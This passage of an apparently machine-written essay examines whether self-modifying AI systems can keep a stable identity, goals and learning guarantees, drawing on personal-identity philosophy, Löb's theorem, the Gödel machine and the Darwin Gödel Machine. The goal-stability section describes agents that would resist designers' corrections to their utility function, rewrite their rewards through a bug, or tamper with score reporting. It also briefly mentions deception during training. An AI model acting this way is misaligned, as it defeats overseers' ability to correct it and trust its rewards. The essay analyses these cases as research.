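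The update moves every state, so none of the four projectors onto a single state commutes with U. The update therefore meets both the stricter and the looser definition of strong self-modification. But Π, which marks states 1 and 2 together, commutes with all three operators. It commutes with D and R because all three are diagonal, and with U because the update swaps the two library states. If running a library is what makes the program the program it is, its identity survives the update and is unconditional by Perrier's own definition.

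No published critic has offered this example, but it follows directly from the definitions. The example conflicts with the paper's general statement that identity in class A is supplemental. The mathematics supports the paper's more careful wording around Corollary 1, which allows for a surviving projector.

Perrier could reply that the example is rigged. If U and D were grids of random numbers, almost certainly no non-trivial projector would commute with both, and the paper says only that a "generic" candidate will fail. But what is typical depends on the kind of update. There are 24 ways to shuffle four states, and nine of them move every state. Six of the nine move the states round in a single loop, which preserves nothing. The other three swap them in pairs, as the library program does, and preserve each pair. With a hundred states, less than 3% of the shuffles that move every state form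 a single loop, and the rest all preserve some non-trivial projector. Real updates are not random, but engineers often divide software into modules so that changes in one won't spread to the others.

A better reply is that the surviving projector may not correspond to anything important. A system could change everything anyone cared about and still share the feature "runs on silicon" with its earlier self. Someone has to decide which features count, because the algebra doesn't determine that. Perrier points out that two observers can therefore reach different verdicts on the same history. An observer who identifies the program by its purpose will say it is still the same system after refiling, while one who identifies it by its filing method will say it isn't. Their disagreement about which features count doesn't show a contradiction in the program.

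The paper exempts people because, it argues, metabolism and the physical unity of the body provide a projector that thinking doesn't disturb. But it also allows the integrity of a system's hardware to play this role. A program that could rewrite all of its code, but not the computer it runs on, would then have something comparable to a body. A defender of the argument would have to explain why a computer can't do for a program what a body does for a person, or restrict the argument to systems that also rebuild their hardware.

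### Is it the liar paradox on a larger scale?

The liar sentence, L, is "this sentence is false". If it's true, then it's false, and if it's false, then it's true. Perrier splits it into an operator T, which finds what "this" refers to, and an idea of falsity. A projector, Π(L), marks the sentence itself. If T and Π(L) commute, then applying T to L gives a multiple of L. On the intended reading that multiple is 1, so "this" refers to the sentence that contains it. Adding the ordinary rule that a sentence is either true or false, never both, produces the contradiction.

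Both ingredients are necessary. "This sentence has five words" also refers to itself, but it's true. Perrier accepts this, noting that the contradiction appears only once one adds the classical account of falsity.

The paper then claims that the commutators in class A follow exactly the same pattern. The self-representation R takes the place of T, because it picks out the system's features. The projectors that mark single features replace Π(L), and the tests, D, replace the context that fixes what "this" means. Since the update interferes with D, the distinction between the description and what it describes is supposed to collapse, as it does in the liar paradox.

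For the patterns to match, the update would have to make R commute with the projectors for single features. By Theorem 1, R usually fails to commute with the update U, but nothing in the theorem implies that the update makes R commute with those projectors.

The library program confirms this. Its R and the projectors for its single states are all diagonal, so they commute even before an update runs. In state 1 the multiple is exactly 1, as in the liar. If this were enough for a paradox, the program would be paradoxical even while idle, when it just has a correct description of its current state.

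The comparison also lacks anything that corresponds to "is false". A self-model that records the filing method as "by author" doesn't describe itself as false. After the update it records "by title", which describes the system at a different time. A man who weighs 80 kilograms in March and 75 in June can report both weights without contradicting himself. There would be a contradiction only if the self-model had to give both answers about the same moment.

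### Does class A fit Priest's inclosure schema?

Perrier also connects class A to the inclosure schema of Graham Priest, a philosopher of logic. According to *Two objections to Priest's Inclosure Schema* (2013), a post on a logicians' blog, Priest thinks the schema captures every paradox of self-reference. Other logicians disagree, and some deny that the liar paradox fits it.

The book review *Beyond the Limits of Thought, by Graham Priest* explains how the schema produces a contradiction. It begins with a collection Ω, containing everything that meets some condition, and a property ψ that Ω has. It also needs a function δ that works on any part x of Ω that has the property ψ. Two things must hold:

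- Transcendence: δ(x) is not in x.
- Closure: δ(x) is in Ω.

Transcendence and Closure are compatible as long as x is smaller than Ω. But every collection counts as a part of itself, so x can also be Ω. In that case δ(Ω) must be outside Ω by Transcendence and inside Ω by Closure, which is a contradiction.

The review illustrates this with the Burali-Forti paradox, which concerns the ordinals, the numbers that mark positions in an order (first, second, third and so on, continuing past all the finite ones). The next ordinal after 1, 2 and 3 is 4, which is an ordinal outside that collection. But the next ordinal after the collection of all ordinals would have to be an ordinal greater than every ordinal, including itself.

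In Perrier's version, Ω is the set of all self-descriptions the system can produce. The function takes a self-description ρ, chooses a state that has that description, updates the state and describes the updated state. This new description is also a self-description the system can produce, so Closure holds. For Transcendence, the paper uses Corollary 2 to show that the new description differs from Uρ, the result of applying the update to the old description.

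But Uρ is only one item, and being different from it is much weaker than being outside the whole of Ω. The function also applies to single descriptions, whereas Priest's applies to collections, so it can't be applied to Ω to get the contradiction. The proof uses only the harmless part of the schema, where 4 isn't among 1, 2 and 3.

In the lamp example, let Ω contain every mixture of the lamp's two states. From the description (1, 0), the function gives (0, 2), while updating the old description gives (0, 1). These results are different, but both are in Ω. The paradox also requires (0, 2) to be outside Ω, which the proof doesn't show and Closure rules out.

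Even a complete inclosure would not convince everyone that the system is impossible. Priest argues that some contradictions are true, and he treats the paradoxes as evidence for this. A critic who uses the schema to prove AGI impossible would therefore have to reject Priest's view of what the schema shows.

### Changing any part and changing every part at once

Even if class A did exclude a stable identity, the critic would still have to show that a superintelligence must belong to it. Perrier's argument relies on maximal adaptivity, which guarantees only that each component has some update that can change it. The stricter definition of strong self-modification requires a single update that disturbs every component. The paper does not justify the step from the first condition to the second.

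Three states are enough to show the difference. Let D have the readings 1, 2 and 3, and let the system have two possible updates, one that swaps states 1 and 2 and one that swaps states 2 and 3. At least one update moves each state, so no state is permanently fixed. But neither update moves every state, because the first leaves state 3 alone and the second leaves state 1 alone.

The stricter definition lacks an argument that superintelligence must meet it. The looser definition avoids this gap, because an update needs to disturb only some of the tests, but an identity can then easily survive. For example, swapping states 1 and 2 would count as strong self-modification, even though state 3 stays fixed and the projector onto it commutes with the update, with D and with an R equal to D. The library program meets both definitions and has an unconditional identity.

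Perrier's opening observation is also a reason to doubt that a system could change everything at once. If whatever does the modifying has to stay the same during the update, then even an update that rewrote every test would not change the machinery carrying it out. A later update could change that machinery, but only by relying on something else.

A critic can reply by considering two updates in a row. Swapping states 1 and 2, and then states 2 and 3, cycles all three states. Taken as a single change, the two updates preserve no non-trivial projector that commutes with D. So a system could preserve such a projector at every step and still preserve none from beginning to end.

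This is a better objection than the one from class A, and the distinction between "any" and "every" doesn't answer it. A choir can replace all its singers over forty years while keeping most of them from one season to the next. Deciding whether this overlap is enough to make it the same choir requires a theory of persistence, which the algebra doesn't supply.

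## Does anything important depend on the system staying the same?

Philosophers have long argued about the choir's problem using the example of a ship. Plutarch reports in his *Life of Theseus*, written around AD 100, that the Athenians preserved the ship in which Theseus had sailed home from Crete, replacing its planks as they rotted. Philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship.

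Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder in *De Corpore* (1655). Suppose someone had kept the old planks and put them back together in their original order. There would then be two ships, one with an unbroken history of use and repair, and the other with all the original wood. Each has a claim to be the ship of Theseus, but at most one of them can be.

### Cores and chains

On a core theory of persistence, a thing lasts only as long as some part or feature of it stays unchanged. The view that a person is an immaterial soul is a core theory, and so is the view that a ship is its keel. On a chain theory, no part or feature has to last the whole time. Each stage only has to overlap enough with the one before and grow out of it in the right way.

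Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher of science, described how a chain can work. In *Protocol Sentences* (1932) he compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it in dry dock. In a 1921 version of the image, the sailors must replace each beam as soon as they remove it, using the rest of the ship as support, and can eventually rebuild the whole ship this way.

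Neurath was writing about knowledge, which he thought people can revise only by relying on other things they accept for the time being. His image also applies to Perrier's observation that whatever does the modifying must stay fixed during the update. The sailors always need some beams to stand on, but these can change from one repair to the next.

### Ten modules, replaced one at a time

Suppose a system has ten modules and replaces one of the original modules at each step. Each step leaves the other nine unchanged, but after ten steps none of the originals remain.

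| What persistence requires | Is it the same system after ten steps? |
|---|---|
| Core: module 7 must stay | No, the original system ended at step 7 |
| Core: the arrangement of ten jobs must stay | Yes, if each new module does the old one's job |
| Direct overlap: at least half the modules must match the original | No, it stopped being the same at step 6 |
| Chain: each stage must keep 90% of the last | Yes |

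The direct-overlap theory violates the rule that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. The system at step 5 shares five modules with the original, so the theory counts them as the same system. The system at step 10 shares five modules with the one at step 5, so those two also count as the same. But the system at step 10 shares no modules with the original, so the theory counts them as different systems.

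Thomas Reid raised the same objection in 1785 to the view, usually attributed to John Locke, that a person is whoever he remembers being. Reid imagined an old general who remembers capturing an enemy standard as a young officer. The officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten it. On this view, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general and the boy are different people. A chain theory avoids this contradiction by counting indirect links as well as direct ones.

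A chain theory still doesn't count every successor as the same system. If engineers replaced all ten modules overnight, there would be no chain, even if the result was exactly like the system ten gradual steps would have produced. A critic may find it odd that the pace matters so much. A chain theorist can reply that in the gradual case the older modules helped select and test each new one, whereas the old system had no part in making the overnight replacement.

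### Why Perrier's projector is a core

Perrier lets the components of a mixture represent a system's parts, so the example fits the algebra. Suppose a system has twenty parts, ten originals and ten replacements. The first update swaps original 1 with replacement 1, the second swaps original 2 with replacement 2, and so on. The projector that marks original 10 commutes with the first nine updates but not with the tenth. The projector for each of the other originals also fails to commute with exactly one update, so no projector that marks only originals commutes with all ten.

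The two kinds of theory differ in the order of "some" and "every":

$$\text{Core: } \exists\, \Pi \;\; \forall k \;\; [U_k, \Pi] = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{Chain: } \forall k \;\; \exists\, \Pi_k \;\; [U_k, \Pi_k] = 0$$

On a core theory, a system keeps its identity only if every update preserves the same non-trivial projector. On a chain theory, the preserved projector can change from one update to the next, as long as successive stages overlap enough. Perrier argues that if the updates can reach every component, no non-trivial projector commutes with all of them, and concludes that the system has no unconditional identity, which follows only if identity requires a core.

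The core can be a job rather than a module. The projector that marks original 3 together with replacement 3 survives all ten updates because it marks the job, regardless of which module does it. This projector is the second row of the table, and it would also fail if a later update moved modules between jobs.

Perrier also lists "causal provenance" among the things a projector might mark. This is not a chain theory, although it sounds like one. A projector sorts states, and two systems with different histories can be in exactly the same state, as a banknote and a perfect forgery can be. A projector could distinguish their histories only if someone wrote them into the state, for example as a log that no update may alter, and that log would be a core. A chain theory requires only that the history happened, whether or not the system keeps a record of it.

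### Parfit's divided man

Hobbes's second ship raises a problem for chain theories too, and Derek Parfit gave it its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined that surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into a different body. Both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. If only one half had survived, most people who accept a psychological view of identity would say that Parfit had survived. But he can't be both people, because they are two, and there is no reason to pick one over the other, so it seems that he is neither. Yet Parfit thought it absurd to consider this as bad as death, since one surviving half would have been a success and the survival of the other can hardly turn that into a failure.

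Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is relation R, not identity. Relation R consists of psychological connection (memories, intentions carried out, lasting traits) and the continuity formed by overlapping chains of such connections. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains that he thought any cause could sustain this relation, even a machine that destroyed his body and built a replica on Mars.

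Anyone with a program's files can copy it, which surgeons can't do with people. Suppose the operators copy the ten-module system at step 5 and use one copy to run a hospital's rosters and the other to run an airline's. Each has an unbroken chain back to the original. A chain theorist can add a rule that identity ends when a chain branches, but then whether the hospital's system is the original depends on whether the airline has kept its copy.

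Not everyone accepts Parfit's conclusion. David Lewis argued in *Survival and Identity* (1976) that two people had been there all along, sharing one body until the operation. Others hold that people are animals, so psychology doesn't settle their identity. Parfit's view also raises some difficulty for defenders of self-modifying systems, because he thought direct connection mattered more than continuity, and over enough steps the direct connections could all disappear. But if each replacement module takes over the old one's records, the system at step 10 could remember everything that happened at step 0.

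### What is a language-model agent?

Philosophers now have to apply these theories to existing software. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers considers what a user is talking to in a chat. The model, meaning the weights, is a poor candidate because it is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation and is used in many others at once. A particular machine is also a poor candidate, because a data centre in New York may process one message and another in Texas the next, and each machine handles many users' conversations. A third candidate is a *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever machines, but a company can switch models halfway through.

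Chalmers settles on the *thread*, a series of instances in which each new instance receives the previous one's conversation history as its own context. This makes his view a chain theory. Congdon (2025) quotes his definition in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, defend the virtual instance instead, because a model stores information about each token (a word or piece of a word) for later steps to use. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the prediction after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier steps. Some of the links carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before it began to write the line.

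Suppose the company switches models after the words "His hunger". The new model can't use the old one's stored information, so it reads the transcript and builds its own, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin think this strongly suggests that a second mind has taken over. But if the same model moves to another server, rereading the transcript recreates almost exactly the same internal states, and they think a single instance may well survive the move. So their view is a chain theory with a core, because the links hold only while the weights stay the same.

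They also take seriously the idea that an individual is a persona, a stable character that the model adopts. If a conversation pushes a helpful assistant into an "evil" persona, one mind may have replaced another. But the new persona can access what the old one stored, which is some reason to say that a single mind has changed character. People usually say this of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain.

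The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks all these candidates fail, and calls the sense of talking to one lasting partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion". He compares it to seeing a different doctor at each appointment, where detailed notes don't turn the new doctor into the old one. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies that two doctors have different brains and pasts, whereas each step of a chat normally uses the same weights and all the text so far. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also argue against Birch. On the other side, Congdon points out that someone could switch between two models at every token and probably still get coherent answers, so a coherent conversation is weak evidence of a lasting individual.

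The reply to the doctor analogy seems right, but it relies on the weights staying fixed, so it wouldn't apply to a system that rewrote them between messages. Such a system would need Chalmers's looser links. Still, people who disagree about this can agree on what the software does. If a user asks an assistant to book a flight and the company switches models halfway through, the user can still get a ticket.

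### What goals, promises and welfare need

Perrier writes that almost every substantive claim about a superintelligence assumes that the system persists. Examples include claims about its goals, its values, its possible welfare, the risk that it deceives people during training, and the need to align it (make its goals acceptable to people). These claims don't all require the same kind of persistence.

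| Claim | The very same thing? | The same goals? | A traceable causal history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pursues a goal for years | No | Yes | Yes, so that later work builds on earlier work |
| It keeps a commitment | Disputed | No | Yes |
| It hides its aims in training and acts on them later | No | Yes | Yes, because something must pass on the plan |
| It is aligned | No | Only acceptable goals at each time | Useful as evidence |
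| It is suffering now | No | No | No |
| Someone can compensate it later | Disputed | No | Yes |

One worker can hand a long task over to another who shares the aim, as the nurses on the hospital ward do. Alignment depends even less on identity. A system that develops terrible goals is dangerous even if it is still the same system, and a different system is safe to the extent that its goals are good. Whether a system's goals would survive if it rewrote itself is a separate question.

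A record of a commitment is also not enough to ensure that a system keeps it. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent might correctly state its role, constraints and goals in separate answers without ever having them all active at once. It could then pass every memory test and still act against its commitments.

The critic's best reply concerns the two disputed rows. Suppose an operator copies an agent on Monday, and on Tuesday one copy defrauds a pensioner while the other takes the minutes of a meeting. They may have identical goals and characters, but only one committed the fraud, so similarity isn't enough for responsibility. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes the related point that consistent traits across conversations don't give a persona the kind of identity that accountability requires. The weights can't provide that identity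 either, because, as *Position* (2025) notes, several agents may be running on one model.

Personhood may also require a system to last over time. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, adopt John Rawls's view that a person is someone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and that people exercise both over a whole life. They write that an AI system that lasted a few minutes could perhaps feel something, but they aren't sure that "momentary personhood" makes sense.

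The critic is right that similarity isn't enough, but a chain theory also requires causal history, which identifies the copy that committed the fraud. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar require memory, stable dispositions and continuing commitments, all of which a chain can supply, and they deliberately avoid choosing a philosophical theory of persistence. Institutions already function without a fixed core. Britain, for example, redeemed the last of its First World War bonds in 2015, long after everyone in the government that issued them had died.

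Some cases remain hard. If the agent commits the fraud before the operator copies it, both copies have a chain back to the crime, and somebody has to decide whether to hold one, both or neither responsible. If a system has changed so much that nothing connects it directly to what it did, blaming it may seem unfair. Parfit thought a convict with weaker connections to his past self might deserve less punishment.

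Engineers could build in a firmer identity than this where people need one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* suggests that identity would be easier to certify in a robot that can't be backed up and that keeps its long-term memory and does all its thinking on its own hardware, which no other system uses. Such a robot would be less free to copy and alter itself, but none of the six definitions of AGI requires that freedom.

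## Can a self-modifying agent keep its goals and go on learning?

The conflict between stability and self-modification also takes two forms that are more practical and arise even if the system's identity is secure. It's unclear what would make an agent keep its goals if it can rewrite them, and an agent that can rewrite how it learns might make a change that leaves it unable to learn.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

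The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable agent has a reason to leave its goals alone. Suppose a system runs a malaria programme with the goal of saving as many lives as possible, and it could replace that goal with collecting stamps. It predicts that after the change it would spend the budget on stamps and more people would die. That outcome is bad by its current goal, so it declines to change.

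Omohundro allowed some exceptions. For example, an agent might gain from adopting a desire for revenge, even revenge that harms the agent itself, and letting its rivals know, because this would make its threats credible. His argument also assumes that the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when these assumptions fail.

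In their model, an agent chooses two things at each step: an action in the world, and the policy or utility function it will use next. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes. They compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | How it predicts its own future actions | Which utility function it uses to judge them | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | As if its policy won't change | The one it will have at the time | Rewrites its goals |
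| Ignorant | As if its policy won't change | The one it has now | May rewrite them by accident |
| Realistic | From the policy it would really have | The one it has now | Keeps them |

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose good play earns an average of 0.5 per step, careless play earns 0.1, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. A steady reward then adds up to ten times its value per step, counting from the step after the change. The hedonistic agent compares 10 with 5 and types the command. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing well either way, so it compares 5 with 5 and is indifferent. The realistic agent predicts that it would stop trying to win, so it compares 1 with 5 and keeps its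 utility function.

Everitt and colleagues prove the general result for realistic agents. If such an agent starts with the best policy by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by that function in every situation it reaches. The proof shows that, at each step, a new policy that would act worse after some possible observation has a lower expected score, so the agent doesn't choose it.

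This result answers the claim that stable goals and the power to rewrite them are contradictory. The model contains an agent with both, which would be impossible if they contradicted each other. Like Hutter's AIXI, the agent can also go on learning about the world without changing its policy. But the agent is idealised. It knows the effect of every rewrite and calculates expected scores over an infinite future, so the theorem doesn't show how to build one.

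The model does rule out one extreme form of self-modification, in which an agent can choose to adopt any policy whatsoever. A policy assigns an action to every possible history. If adopting each policy were a separate action, there would be at least as many actions as policies. But there are always more policies than actions, for the same reason that a set always has more subsets than members. Everitt and colleagues avoid the contradiction by allowing only policies with names, such as those that a computer program can express, which excludes nothing that a computer could run.

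A realistic agent protects bad goals as firmly as good ones. If its designers made a mistake in its utility function, it will resist their attempts to fix the mistake. If they meant the utility function to improve as the agent learns more about what people want, the agent may rewrite itself to stop that learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports the score, since that would leave its utility function unchanged.

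### The Gödel machine

A real agent has to find out what a rewritten version of itself would do. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, does this by proof. It runs a problem-solving program alongside one that searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, initial software, utility function and assumptions about the environment. If the search program finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its code, including the search program.

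Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal", provided its axioms are consistent. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, explain that a globally optimal rewrite is worth more than waiting for the search program to find an alternative. The value of waiting already includes any better rewrites the machine might find later.

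No algorithm can settle every question about every program, but a Gödel machine doesn't need one, because it can leave its code alone whenever it finds no proof that a change would help. As a result, it may hardly ever change anything. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an apparently obvious improvement, adding a new testing tool to a coding agent. Nobody can derive from axioms whether the tool would help, because that depends on how the agent's language model was trained and what the agent is working on.

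### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Even an agent that could find every proof that exists would have trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □P mean "T has a proof of P". Someone who trusts T would expect it to prove □P → P for every statement P, meaning that if T has a proof of P, then P is true. Löb showed that T can do this only for statements that it already proves:

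$$\text{If } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. Add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that T has no proof of P.
3. If T has no proof of P, then adding "P is false" to T is consistent. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency.
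4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent.
5. So "P is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam, and acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. It's considering handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because the point of a faster successor is that it will find actions the program hasn't thought of. So the program needs a general argument:

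1. The successor will open gate 5 only if it has found a proof in T that doing so is safe.
2. So if the successor opens gate 5, T proves that opening gate 5 is safe.
3. To conclude that opening gate 5 really is safe, the program must prove in T that *if* T proves it safe, *then* it is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves that opening gate 5 is safe.
5. The same applies to every other action the successor might take. So the argument works only if T already proves that all of them are safe, including opening every gate at once during a flood.

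The obstacle arises even if the successor is an exact copy, so the program can't use this argument to justify leaving itself running. A Gödel machine can still adopt a faster sorting routine if it can prove the benefit directly. It is harder for the machine to justify adopting a new search program whose benefit would come from proofs that nobody has found yet.

Perrier likens class A to this obstacle, but the obstacle doesn't depend on a system changing the tests by which it identifies itself. It limits what the first program can prove about its successor in advance, but doesn't show that the successor is unsafe or will have different goals. If the successor shows its proof before opening a gate, the first program can check each line. People also make plans without having proved that their own reasoning will be sound tomorrow.

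### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way around the problem is for each program to build a successor that uses a weaker formal system. The systems form a sequence starting with T₀, and each later system adds an axiom that the one before it proves only truths. A program that uses T₁₀ can then trust a successor that uses T₉, because this doesn't require it to trust its own system. But that successor can trust only one that uses T₈. After ten handovers, the program uses T₀ and there is no weaker system in the sequence for its successor. Each generation can also prove less than the last, which conflicts with the aim of self-improvement.

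Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe parametric polymorphism, in which every generation uses the same axioms. The system contains a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. One axiom is roughly that if κ is above zero, anything the system proves is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. This differs slightly from □P → P, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. But each handover lowers κ by one, so the guarantee covers only a finite number of handovers. An agent with a goal for the indefinite future can't prove that this number will be large enough.

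Other researchers gave up certainty. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that a system can know its own probabilities to any finite precision, though not exactly. If it gives a statement a probability of 0.9, for example, it can be certain that this probability is between 0.89 and 0.91. Their proof shows that such a system exists but doesn't provide a way to compute it. Benja Fallenstein showed in 2014 that this kind of self-trust can also let an agent put off a task forever. An agent that has to press a button at some point can be confident every day that it will press it later, and never press it.

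*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, presents a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The algorithm treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from a limited stake. As a result, it learns to trust its own future probabilities. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that might be, and it is far too slow for practical use.

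### Testing a rewrite instead of proving it

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that gives it instructions, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each of 80 rounds:

1. The DGM picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
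2. The parent reads the logs from its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks, starting with ten and going up to 200 if it does well.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had added a way to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and had begun making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

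These gains didn't depend entirely on the tasks used to select the agents. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same model.

The experiment also showed how self-modification can go wrong. Some agents lost the ability to edit code, and the DGM discarded them. In a comparison run without an archive, every change had to build on the latest working version, and a bad change made later improvements harder. The archive let the DGM go back to earlier agents, including those that did worse at first but led to better ones, as happened twice among the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent. In another comparison run, the original agent made all the changes and progress soon levelled off, so the agents did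 get better at making modifications by modifying themselves.

The DGM rewrote its agents' tools, prompts and working methods, but not the language model, the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. It isn't a Gödel machine in Schmidhuber's sense, because it doesn't prove anything. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a Gödel machine wasn't feasible until language-model agents arrived, and describes the DGM as relaxing the requirement for proof.

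Several later systems changed more. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants, using a measure its designers chose. It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites the software around its language model, especially its tools, while working on a task. The system in *Hyperagents* (2026) combines the part that does tasks and the part that proposes modifications in one editable program, so it can also change its own method of modification. But it keeps the DGM's archive and branches from earlier agents in the same way. These systems show that a lot can change while something else stays fixed, but not what happens when nothing is fixed.

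### How much can an agent learn from limited data?

Testing has limits too, because an agent can do well on the examples it was tested on and badly on new ones. Wang and colleagues ask when a self-modifying agent can still have a guarantee against this.

They measure an agent's capacity by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of examples for which a family of yes-or-no rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, one family consists of the rules that answer yes to every number at or above some cut-off. These rules can give either answer for a single number, but with two different numbers, such as 3 and 7, no cut-off gives yes for the smaller and no for the larger, so the family has a VC dimension of 1.

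A "distribution-free" guarantee gives a number of independent examples that is enough to reach a given accuracy, whatever process generates them. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all rules it could reach through edits it would accept has finite VC dimension.

The proof has two halves. If the VC dimension is at most K, then with m examples and a probability of at least 1 − δ, every rule's error on those examples is close to its true error:

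$$|\text{true error} - \text{observed error}| \le c\sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here c is a constant. Since this holds for all the rules at once, the rule that fits the examples best is also close to the best overall. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any number m there are 2m cases for which the rules allow every pattern of answers. After m examples, at least half of these cases are still unseen, and the examples give no information about them. If the correct answers were chosen at random, the agent would get about half of the unseen cases wrong, so its average error would be at least a quarter.

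To see how quickly the guarantee can weaken, ignore c and δ. With 10,000 examples and a capacity of 100, the bound is √(100/10,000), or 0.1. Suppose each edit doubles the agent's capacity:

| Edits | Capacity | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 12,800 | 1.13 |

After seven edits the bound is above 1, so it no longer gives any information, because an error rate can't exceed 1. But the capacity is still finite, and 1.28 million examples would bring the bound back to 0.1.

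An earlier version of the paper limited the capacity of each family of rules separately. This isn't enough, because an agent could move through a series of families with one rule in each. Each family would have a VC dimension of zero, but together they could contain rules for every possible pattern. The current version corrects this by limiting the capacity of the whole collection.

Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents would keep increasing their capacity until they lost the guarantee. They assume an agent whose utility function rewards extra capacity for its own sake. A designer could leave out that reward, but this wouldn't restore the guarantee if the agent could still reach ever larger families for other reasons.

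The proposed remedy, the Two-Gate rule, allows an edit only if it reduces the error on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the agent within a fixed capacity limit. With high probability, every allowed edit then reduces the true error by at least a chosen minimum. If an agent starts with an error of 30%, the lowest possible error within the limit is 10%, and the minimum improvement is two percentage points, it can make at most ten edits. More data would allow a higher capacity limit. The agent must also be unable to remove the rule, or must change it only in ways that keep the limit in force.

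### Does losing the guarantee mean losing the ability to learn?

A worst-case guarantee has to cover every process that could generate the data, including ones designed to mislead the agent. An agent that loses this guarantee can still learn well from the data it encounters. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on pictures with random labels. The networks memorised the labels, so they had enough capacity to fit meaningless patterns. When trained on the correct labels, networks of the same design still did well on new pictures.

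In the earlier version of their paper, Wang and colleagues claimed that a self-modifying agent builds up risk over hundreds of edits that "no implicit bias can rescue". An implicit bias is a training method's tendency to favour rules that work on new data. In the current version, they claim only that nobody can give models with very large capacity a distribution-free guarantee, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming such models must fail.

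The earlier version also reported two experiments that the current one leaves out. In one, a learner with 150 training examples could move to increasingly complicated formulas. Its test error was 0.409 when it accepted any increase in capacity that didn't worsen its fit to the training data, and 0.350 under the Two-Gate rule. This supports the advice to limit capacity. But the learner without that rule still got about 59% of yes-or-no answers right, although the researchers had deliberately made many of the labels wrong, so it had become worse at learning without losing the ability altogether. In the other, the family of rules stayed the same but one learner trained for much longer, and the gap between its training error and its test error grew and stayed larger.

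Learning theory also offers a weaker guarantee for some families with infinite capacity. Suppose the rules an agent can reach form a sequence of families, each with a finite VC dimension. With enough examples, a learner that demands stronger evidence before choosing a rule from a more complicated family can get arbitrarily close to the performance of any particular rule. But the number of examples it needs depends on the rule, and no single number is enough for all of them.

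An actual computer has limited memory, too. A machine with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states, so it can hold at most that many different rules, and their VC dimension can't exceed n. Its capacity becomes infinite only if it can keep adding memory forever. But for a machine with one gigabyte, n is eight billion, so the bound may be too large to be useful in practice even though the rules are still learnable in principle.

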